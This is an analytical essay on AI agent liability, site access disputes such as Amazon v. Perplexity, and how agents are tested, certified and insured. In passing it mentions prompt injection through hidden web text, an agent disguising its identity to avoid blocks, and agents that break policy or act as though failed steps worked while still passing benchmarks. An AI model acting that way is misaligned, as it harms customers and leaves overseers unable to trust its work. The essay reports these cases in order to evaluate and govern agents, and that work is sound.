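The last row covers most of the mistakes that people fear from a shopping agent. The directive limits compensation to injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from any of these, does not by itself trigger liability. An overpayment moves money to someone else without damaging it, even if money in a bank account counts as property. A poor choice of flight is also not obviously a lack of safety. Money lost because of a covered harm does count, so the person who fell ill could claim lost wages.

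A person can claim for a laptop used for both work and private purposes, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. But if the agent wipes the files on it, the recitals exclude any data that the owner also uses for work. Many people keep work and private email in one inbox, and they might recover nothing if an agent deleted it.

For harms it does cover, the directive helps claimants prove what went wrong inside an AI system, which is the hardest part of suing over one. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The provider can try to rebut these presumptions.

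A provider cannot use a contract to exclude this liability to an injured person, or reduce it because a third party contributed to the damage. If a prompt injection, such as hidden text on a web page, led a defective agent to delete the family's photographs, the provider would owe the full amount even though a stranger wrote the text. The provider might escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but prompt injection is a well-known weakness.

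The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable. Companies that deploy agents cannot claim under the directive for their own losses, so the shop with the cheap laptops would still depend on its contract.

### Deployers' duties under the EU's AI Act

Product liability falls mainly on providers, but the EU's AI Act also gives deployers duties that depend on what they use the agent for. Since February 2025, the Act has barred deployers from certain uses, such as manipulating people into decisions that cause them significant harm. It has also required them since then to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with, though the European Commission has proposed relaxing this duty. Since August 2026, deployers have also had to disclose deepfakes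 and tell people when a system is trying to recognise their emotions.

Deployers have few other duties for most agents that sell goods, handle refunds or adjust a building's cooling. The provider must design the system to let people know that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A company that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer, so it must meet this requirement itself.

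The heaviest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, which include choosing job applicants, deciding on dismissals, assessing creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the people affected that it is in use. An agent like Luna, which interviewed applicants for Andon Market and recommended a dismissal, would count as high-risk if it did the same in the EU.

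The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. A company that uses an agent for either should check the amended text, because the duties would already apply under the original version.

### Financial firms in the UK

Like a shop, a UK bank answers for its agent under consumer law, but it also answers under FCA rules. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, with products that meet their needs and offer fair value, communications they can understand, and useful support.

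Suppose a bank's savings agent moves customers into an account that pays a bonus if they make no withdrawals. Every statement the agent makes is true, but thousands of customers who withdraw money regularly lose the bonus and end up worse off. In an ordinary contract dispute, those customers might struggle to identify a broken promise. Under the Duty, the bank must check how its customers fared and deal with the problem.

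The Senior Managers Regime adds personal accountability. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says the regime began in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. According to Mills, the FCA must approve each named executive, and a formal document sets out that person's responsibilities. A manager must take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in that area.

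The head of savings would not automatically be at fault for the agent's choices. The FCA would want to know whether that person had the agent tested on customers who withdraw often, set limits on what it could move, and acted on early complaints. A manager who relied on the provider's assurances about these things would be in a weak position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, vendors or language models.

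Mills recommends keeping both sets of rules. The rules focus on outcomes and accountability, so they apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. No firm that responded to the review asked for a different model of accountability, which is modest evidence that the model works, since firms usually ask for lighter rules when they can. Mills also thinks personal accountability could restrain firms in a race to adopt AI. A firm may treat a fine as a cost of growing quickly, but a manager who could be punished personally has more reason to object.

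Mills expects the Duty to come under strain as agents become more autonomous. An agent might make thousands of small decisions about a customer's money after a single consent, and the customer could lose out for months before noticing. The review therefore calls for guidance on what counts as reasonable steps and how firms can prove good outcomes. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that this means continuous monitoring, not a single check before launch.

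Unclear liability can also limit what an agent does. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a firm that cannot tell who would pay for a loss caused by somebody else's agent will probably insist that a person confirm each step. Customers would then get agents that keep interrupting them.

The FCA has so far kept to Mills's approach. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice without proposing new rules, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would deal with problems, and the FCA found that adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. It also expects firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). In late November it reminded firms using agents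 that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

In its consultation response, the government aims to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust. If firms save money by keeping less detailed records of who was responsible for what, managers may find it harder to show that they took reasonable steps with an agent.

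## Whether a user's permission is enough to enter a bank or shop site

A company can switch off its own agent, but it has much less control over the agents that customers send to its website. A customer who tells her agent to buy something on Amazon consents to the agent using her account, but Amazon owns the computers that run the site and may not consent to the agent using them.

When a user shops for herself, her permission and the site's rarely conflict. Amazon, for example, consents by letting her open an account, and her own consent is not in doubt. But a company can want her as a customer and still object to her agent, which ignores advertisements, may check a rival's prices and might do something she never intended. If the agent uses her login, the company may not know whether it is dealing with her or the agent.

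### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of the browser, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions on what to do next. The user's browser makes every request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

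Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it objected again afterwards. A browser describes itself to websites in a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to send a string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first detected and blocked the Assistant.

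In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A company can sue if this costs it at least $5,000 in a year. To meet that threshold, Amazon pointed to the hours its staff spent building tools to block Comet.

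The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, indicated that the case was close but sided with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that on 9 March 2026 she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, barring Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. She found that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The ban never took effect because the appeals court paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

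Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it caused promotional messages to go out to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop, but it continued. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a platform can revoke a company's access even if users shared their logins.

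The 2016 opinion compared a user's permission to the key to a safe deposit box. A customer may lend a friend her key, but if the friend arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him, her permission doesn't get him back in. The analogy is persuasive mainly because of the shotgun. It is less obvious that a bank should be able to turn away a harmless friend running an errand.

### The ruling of 4 August

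The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction without overruling *Power Ventures*, which had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. In Amazon's case, the judges asked who had accessed the computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the court wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before it, the court concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not gain access by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

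The court was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking that law by entering Amazon's site, its users might be guilty of helping.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details. Amazon's best reply came in its request for a rehearing. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's example of a user who says only "order paper towels". Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through the pages, so Amazon argues that the user never chose to visit. This is a good objection to the Safari comparison, since Safari users choose where to shop themselves. But the user did choose to let an agent shop with her Amazon login, and someone who sends an assistant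 out for paper towels is usually still the customer of whichever shop the assistant picks. The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong), or whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as entering the site itself.

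Many agents don't run on the user's computer. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses its own virtual computer. Under a rule based on which machine contacts Amazon, the same order for paper towels could be lawful from one agent and hacking from another. Wu would have courts ask whom the agent was acting for, and presume that a provider shares its user's authorisation unless it used the session for its own purposes. The presumption would cover buying the towels, but not using the user's login to collect prices for the provider's own product.

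This is a better test, because users care what an agent does with their account and seldom know where it runs. It is harder to apply, though, because Amazon can see an agent's requests but not the user's instructions, and might have to sue to get them.

### Contracts and blocking

The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers more clearly than they bind Perplexity. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the provisions on agents cover users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". It also reports that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts and then reversed that decision. Retailers have an obvious reason to prefer suing a software company to penalizing their own customers.

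Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles, won an important ruling under the CFAA, the US anti-hacking law, but later lost on LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Eric Goldman, a law professor, is concerned that if every site could enforce such terms against visitors, people would need to check the rules before using ordinary software. He says this in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, while acknowledging that Amazon had made its wishes clear.

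Amazon returned to the trial court on 21 September with an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If that version gives Perplexity's servers a more direct role, the reasoning of the August ruling may not protect it.

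Amazon can also block an agent it detects, and the ruling does not require it to let one in. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords and that anything a user shares is stored securely.

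Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that advertises Amazon's goods as part of its own service, but it fits an agent that collects one customer's order less well, since restaurants don't usually refuse to serve a customer's friend. Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which Wu notes makes purchases on other retailers' websites. Amazon's principle would let those retailers turn Buy for Me away.

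### Banks and read-only access

Banks have more to lose from a bad login than shops do. In October 2026, US banks moved to block agents that log in with customers' passwords. They still allowed read-only connections, in which an access token lets the agent see balances and transactions but not move money.

There are strong security reasons not to share passwords with agents. Anyone who has a customer's password can add a new payee or change the address on the account, and thieves who breach an agent's provider could get the passwords of all its users. The bank's records would show only that the customer logged in, so if a payment were disputed, the bank could not tell whether the customer, her agent or a thief had sent it.

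A read-only connection solves most of this, but an agent's provider may still collect more data than its users expect. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes users' allegations that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even when they have switched off access to their browsing history. Those addresses can contain account numbers.

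Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. Suppose a customer has $20,000 in an account that pays 0.4%, or $80 a year, and another bank pays 4%, or $800. An agent could move her money overnight and check rates again every month. If 100,000 such customers left, the bank would lose $2 billion in deposits, and raising its rate to 4% to keep them would cost $72 million a year. A read-only agent can tell the customer about the better rate, but she has to make the transfer herself, which many people never get round to doing.

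Banks may be restricting agents both for security and to protect their deposits. The evidence of harm so far is thin, since the reports behind the restrictions did not establish widespread losses. What banks offer instead will be better evidence of their motives. A bank worried only about security could give an agent its own credential, with a low payment limit and a list of approved payees, and let the customer cancel it at any time. A bank that offers only read-only access, however well an agent identifies itself, is probably protecting its deposits as well. Liability for an agent's mistakes explains less in the US, where the law and the banks' new contracts already put much of that loss on customers.

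### The unsettled open banking rule

US law gives customers some right to share their bank data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires financial firms to give consumers their account information on request. The Act defines a consumer to include an agent or representative acting for an individual. Congress did not write this definition with language models in mind, and it remains unclear whether an AI agent's provider always qualifies as a representative.

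In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule requiring banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised, through a connection built for software. The rule did not allow those companies to use the customer's own password for that connection, which matched the banks' position on password sharing, but banks still sued. In 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, decided to rewrite the rule and asked for views on who counts as a representative and whether banks may charge fees. A federal court in Kentucky then barred it from enforcing the 2024 version during the rewrite.

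For now, banks that offer read-only access do so largely on their own terms. Even the 2024 rule would not have helped a customer who wanted an agent to move her savings, because it covered information and did not require banks to carry out an agent's instructions. In the UK and the EU, by contrast, banks must accept payments that customers make through a payment initiation service, though this requirement covers payment accounts and not every savings product.

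### Agents that identify themselves

If an agent identified itself, a site could record its actions separately and limit or stop it without locking out the customer. A user-agent string is a poor way for an agent to identify itself, because any program can send any text. Under a proposed internet standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator adds a digital signature to each request, which the site can check. A thief's program could not then pass itself off as a well-known company's agent, though it could still pretend to be a person.

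An agent that identifies itself is also the easiest to block. If Perplexity had sent the string that Amazon wanted, Amazon could have shut out the Assistant at once. When an agent gains nothing by identifying itself, its provider has a reason to disguise it. Sites then have to guess which visitors are human, and they may mistake people who click unusually fast or use accessibility software for agents. A duty to identify agents is therefore likely to work better if identified agents also have some right to enter.

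Delegation rights would let a person use an agent for things she may do herself, and a company could not refuse the agent just because it is software. Wu's presumption would protect providers from hacking claims, but a delegation right would also limit a site's power to block their agents.

The economic argument is that a shop may block an agent even when letting it in would leave shoppers and shops better off overall. Suppose an agent finds the same goods at a rival shop, which saves the shopper $5 in time and money and moves $6 of profit from the first shop to the rival. The shopper gains $5, and the two shops together lose nothing. But the first shop would want at least $6 to let the agent look at its prices, and the shopper would pay at most $5, so they cannot agree on a price and the shop blocks the agent. The digital rights group EFF similarly objects that Amazon is trying to block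 tools that can steer shoppers towards competitors.

The argument is weaker if agents also cause harm. They can overload a site with requests, and they ignore the advertising that helps pay for low prices. A shop that loses this income may charge everyone more, including people without agents. Shoppers might also gain less than in the example, since some agents take the first offer they receive. Amazon told the Ninth Circuit that the Assistant might not pick the best price, though the court found this weak evidence of harm to Amazon.

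I think these objections justify putting conditions on a user's right to delegate to an agent, rather than denying the right altogether. The case is strongest for banks, where switching is tedious and the sums are large. A bank could require an agent to identify itself and use its own credential, and could limit how much money it moves in a day. The bank would also need the power to shut out an agent that had misbehaved. Since the bank would gain from finding misbehaviour, a regulator would have to hear complaints from agents' providers.

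## Testing, certifying and insuring agents

Banks that let in outside agents and shops that rent them have to decide which agents are good enough. The provider's word is a poor guide because the provider wants the sale. Banks and shops need assurance, which is evidence about an agent that people other than its maker can rely on. This evidence comes from testing, audit, certification or supervision.

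An insurer promises to pay if an agent causes a loss. It has to judge the agent to set a price, so outsiders can learn something from who gets cover and what it costs, although insurance, unlike testing and certification, isn't meant to inform them.

| | Who produces the evidence | Who relies on it | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Anyone who gives the agent tasks and scores the results | Whoever is choosing an agent | Usually nothing, unless a contract promised a result |
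| Audit | An auditor who compares a company's records and practices with stated requirements | The company's board, large customers, regulators | The client may have a claim against the auditor; outsiders rarely do |
| Certification | A body that decides, after an audit or tests, that the requirements are met | Buyers who cannot examine the agent themselves | The body can withdraw the certificate, but the buyer keeps the loss |
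| Supervision | A public authority that can demand information | The public, indirectly | The authority can order changes or fine the firm, but seldom compensates anyone |
| Insurance | An insurer, when it sets its price | The policyholder | The insurer pays the claims |

Auditors and certifiers normally earn their fees from the companies they examine, and seldom lose much when an agent they approved goes wrong. An insurer's opinion is worth taking seriously mainly because the insurer loses money when an agent it covers goes wrong.

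### A simulated customer and a real database

A tester can check a chatbot by reading its answers, but checking an agent that issues refunds requires knowing which refunds it issued and whether it should have. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (tau, for "tool-agent-user"), from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in two imaginary companies, a shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools the agent can use to read and change it, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left.

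In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her brief tells her to ask how much each would save and choose the larger saving. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the water bottle and the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64", regardless of how the rest of the conversation went. Vending-Bench and AssetOpsBench likewise score an agent's work in a simulated business.

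Sierra has extended the test twice. τ²-bench added a telecoms company, where some necessary steps use tools that only the customer can operate (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). τ³-bench added a bank and voice conversations, and Sierra also corrected some of the older tasks. Barres, one of the developers, dates τ³-bench to March 2026.

The bank test is much harder than the shop test. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) spread the bank's rules across 698 documents, and the agent can learn of many of its tools only by reading those documents. A customer who has lost a wallet may ask the agent to freeze a card when the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

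### The newest scores

Scores on the bank tasks have doubled since March, when GPT-5.2 led by completing 25.5% of them on the first try. A later update, Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, listed GPT-5.5 first with 37.4%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists Qwen3.8 Max first on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The testers may have set up the agents differently, which could account for some of the rise. The best agent still fails about half the tasks, and better search would not prevent all of those failures. At launch, the strongest model scored only 39.7% even when the researchers gave it the right documents.

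Models score much higher on the airline tasks. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many different models, ranked GPT-5.1 first on its *τ²-Bench* page on 20 November 2026, with 80.0%. GPT-5.1 was then a year old, and the top 20 entries were within 3.3 points of one another. A single model's score often varies by one to four points between runs, so the ranking at the top is little help in choosing a model. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host models.

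Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on the airline, retail and telecoms tasks, a little higher than OpenRouter's figures. OpenRouter notes that changing the model that plays the customer shifts every score. Scores from different testers are comparable only if they used the same customer model and the same version of the tasks.

### Succeeding every time

A shop will meet the same request from thousands of customers, so it needs an agent that gets the request right every time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all of k independent tries at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If every try at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is

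p × p × … × p = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of getting eight out of eight.

Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only when all tasks are equally hard for the agent. Suppose a shop receives ten kinds of request, and its agent always handles nine correctly and always fails at the tenth. Its average is 90%, and its pass^8 is also 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. If the agent instead succeeds every time on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the others, the average is still 90%, but pass^8 is about 58%. Differences in difficulty between tasks can only raise pass^k above the simple estimate, so an agent with a 90% average has a pass^8 of at least 43%, provided the tries are independent.

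Testers therefore measure pass^k separately for each task. They run the task n times, count the c successes, and calculate C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k tries in which every try succeeded. With eight successes in ten tries, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 62%.

The simple power can differ greatly from the measured figure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Microsoft, gave models 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two internal support desks, and ran each task 20 times.

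| Agent and test | One try | Tries in a row (k) | Simple power | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail (2024) | 61% | 8 | 2% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.5, τ³ banking | 37.4% | 4 | 2% | 20.6% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 57.4% | 20 | 0.001% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 66.5% | 20 | 0.03% | 47.5% |

Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% overall, but it completed nearly half the tasks in all 20 tries and averaged only about 36% on the rest. This breakdown is more useful to a deployer than the overall figure, because the deployer can hand over the tasks the agent always completed and keep people on the others. An agent that fails a task one time in seven still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the agent will never fail.

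Programmers often use a measure that gives higher scores, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. It suits code, because a programmer can run the tests and keep the version that works. A shop's agent has to get a refund right the first time, so pass@k overstates how reliable it is. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the business tasks at least once in 20 tries but only 11% every time.

Average scores also hide differences between types of work. Claude Opus 5 scored 81% on retail tasks but 50% on travel bookings, where the older GPT-5.4 scored 68%. Across all the models, about 80% of failures came from poor recovery after a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and some agents carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent made an incorrect change that went through, the kind of failure a customer or accountant discovers later.

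### What a pass can hide

The τ tests check the final result, not every step the agent took to reach it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass after processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids. Im (2026), whose main experiment is described below, cites an analysis of the τ² airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was right. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores and found agents doing arithmetic without the calculator the rules required. Even if those sums were right, a company that relies on the score would have no warning that later ones might be wrong.

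An agent can pass some test tasks by doing nothing. When a customer asks the airline to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow it to cancel, the database should stay unchanged. OpenRouter points out that an agent that refused every request, or transferred everyone to a human, would pass such a task. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, passed one of these tasks by citing the right rule, but in another run it cancelled the same booking and promised a $208 refund.

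The checks can also be too strict. In one airline task, the agent must state how much a customer saved by downgrading five reservations, and the checking program searches its messages for "23553". An agent that correctly answers "$23,552.50" fails. An agent that wrongly answered $14,965 also failed, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard counts known faults in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50. Every fix to the ambiguous tasks changed the customer's instructions or the expected actions, but not the airline's policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, where one allows a workaround and the other does not. Human staff at a real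 airline with that policy would have the same problem, so writing the tests can be a good way to find unclear rules.

The simulated customer is the least realistic part of these tests. OpenRouter has seen its simulated customer end a conversation early, reveal its private instructions and keep a stuck agent in a loop. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users do not reliably stand in for people, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had human annotators play the same customers to measure how their behaviour differs. Li and colleagues' simulated user is cooperative and never changes its goal. The staff who talked Claudius into discount codes were less cooperative and less consistent, so a test without such people probably overstates how well an agent would do in a shop.

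### Grading without an answer key

Tests like these work because somebody has written down the right answers. Once an agent is serving real customers, there is no list of right answers, so companies often use another language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent did well.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a judge that reads transcripts with a database check on 2,160 airline and retail runs. When the judge read a transcript twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of runs, and it passed 92.3% of the runs that the check had failed. Two people graded a sample of 120 runs by hand and found 11 in which the agent made a change it should not have made. The judge passed all 11, apparently because a polite conversation about a forbidden cancellation reads much like good service. Giving it the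 policy did not help.

The strongest judge Im tried still passed six of the 11. When given the policy, it caught all of them but also failed most of the correct runs. A company using it would either miss forbidden refunds or spend time investigating good ones.

A rule with no AI in it caught all 11 by checking whether the data had changed when the task did not call for it. The rule was bound to catch them, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if it contained such a change. It also needs someone to record what each task calls for, but a company can do this for much of its work. For example, a customer's question about where a parcel is should never lead to a refund, and a program can flag every case where it does.

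Im's agents ran on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which are old models, so the share of runs with forbidden changes (11.1% without safeguards) may well be lower today. The judges' leniency matters more, because companies use judges to find out whether their agents have improved. Im also tested safeguards that checked each change before it went through, but they did not significantly reduce the share of runs with forbidden changes. In the runs that Im traced, the checker rejected valid requests because the summary it received left out the order's status or the customer's proof of identity, so companies need to test their safeguards as well as their agents.

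### What a certificate shows

Few buyers can run these tests themselves, but a certificate gives them someone else's conclusion. The two certificates that agent providers are most likely to display cover quite different things.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies to agents themselves. The company is a San Francisco start-up that also arranges insurance for agents.

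| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages its AI | An agent's security, safety, reliability and handling of data, and its company's controls |
| Who examines it | An independent certification body | An outside auditor, together with technical testers |
| How often | An audit each year, with full renewal after three | A yearly certificate, with new technical tests at least every quarter |
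| What remains open | Whether any particular agent works | How the agent behaves outside the tests and between them |

A company with excellent procedures can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its refund agent fails one request in five. The certificate is still useful because it suggests that someone at the company is responsible for noticing such failures. Buyers should check that its stated scope includes the part of the business that makes the agent.

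AIUC-1 comes closer to what a buyer wants to know, but an agent can pass even a good test and still make many mistakes. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that is 0.3%, so a certified agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could still make about 30 mistakes a day. An attacker would also look for requests that the testers had not tried.

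An agent can also change after the test, as the Gemini shopping agent's preferences did when Google updated the model. A provider may change the model, the instructions or the tools many times in a quarter. A useful certificate would identify the version tested and list the changes that require a new test.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has an incentive to set a standard that many companies can meet, because it earns money when they do. Its insurance business gives it a reason to keep the standard strict, since weak certificates would lead to claims. That reason is stronger the more of the loss the company bears itself, rather than the insurers behind it.

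### What providers disclose

The AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, suggests that buyers often cannot use a provider's own test results in place of a certificate, because none have been published. Its 2025 edition, published in February 2026, covered 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents that worked with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent.

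A company that publishes no test results may still have tested its agent thoroughly, but a buyer cannot tell whether it did. A published evaluation of the underlying model is not enough either. It would not have covered the stray access token or the instant deletion through which PocketOS lost its database.

### Official practice

Governments have so far mostly offered guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users use it responsibly. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but its advice covers the kinds of things an insurer or a sensible auditor would ask about.

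In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agents' security and identity and the protocols they use to work together. This kind of work could eventually help with assurance, because a bank can apply a provider's test results to an agent only if it can tell that the agent is the one that was tested.

Besides issuing guidance, the FCA runs AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems on real markets with the regulator's support. This can expose problems that tests with simulated customers do not. Only a small number of firms take part, all of them volunteers, so a good result for one bank's savings agent is weak evidence about another's. The examples of good and poor practice the FCA published in October reach far more firms, but each firm has to work out which example its own agent resembles.

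US state bank supervisors also have an AI framework. Their examiners can ask for a bank's internal records, which gives them better evidence than almost anyone else in this section has. Customers never see most of this evidence because US bank examination findings are confidential. They benefit if an examiner makes a bank fix its agent, but they can't use the examination to choose between banks.

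### Insurance and its exclusions

If a hotel's agent refunds £30,000 to guests who were not entitled to it, the hotel may have no insurance policy that covers the loss. Liability insurance pays what a company owes to other people, but here the hotel has given away its own money. Crime and cyber policies usually require a thief or an attacker. If the agent had quoted guests a wrong price and the hotel had to compensate them, professional liability cover might pay, depending on its wording.

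Many older policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover harm involving it, and insurers have begun to add explicit exclusions. Since January 2026, optional wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for US insurers, has allowed them to write general liability policies that exclude injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. For professional liability and similar policies, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI.

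Verisk's wording concerns systems that create content or responses. If an agent built on a language model let an office freeze and a pipe burst, it would probably fall within that wording. The numerical controllers that Google and Trane tested might not, even if they caused the same damage. A landlord who replaces an old controller with an agent built on a language model could therefore lose cover without noticing.

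In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer policies for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Insurers can manage this risk because they can measure the fall, but a company whose agent was poor from the start could not claim. American Express's cover for mistaken purchases is simpler for the customer, and the company limits its exposure by offering it only on its own cards.

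### Setting a price with few losses

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are few for agents, and little can be learned from their absence. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 shops for a year without a large claim. By the rule for clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1% a year. If a large claim costs $500,000, the expected annual cost per shop is anywhere between almost nothing and $5,000. With 30,000 shops and no claims, the upper figure would fall to $50, but by then most of the shops would have replaced their agents with newer ones.

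Test scores are of limited use to insurers because they count every failure equally. An agent that fails 20% of its tasks by passing customers to a human may cost the insurer nothing, while one that fails 5% by sending refunds to the wrong people could be ruinous. An insurer would learn more from the number of forbidden changes in Im's runs than from the overall pass rate.

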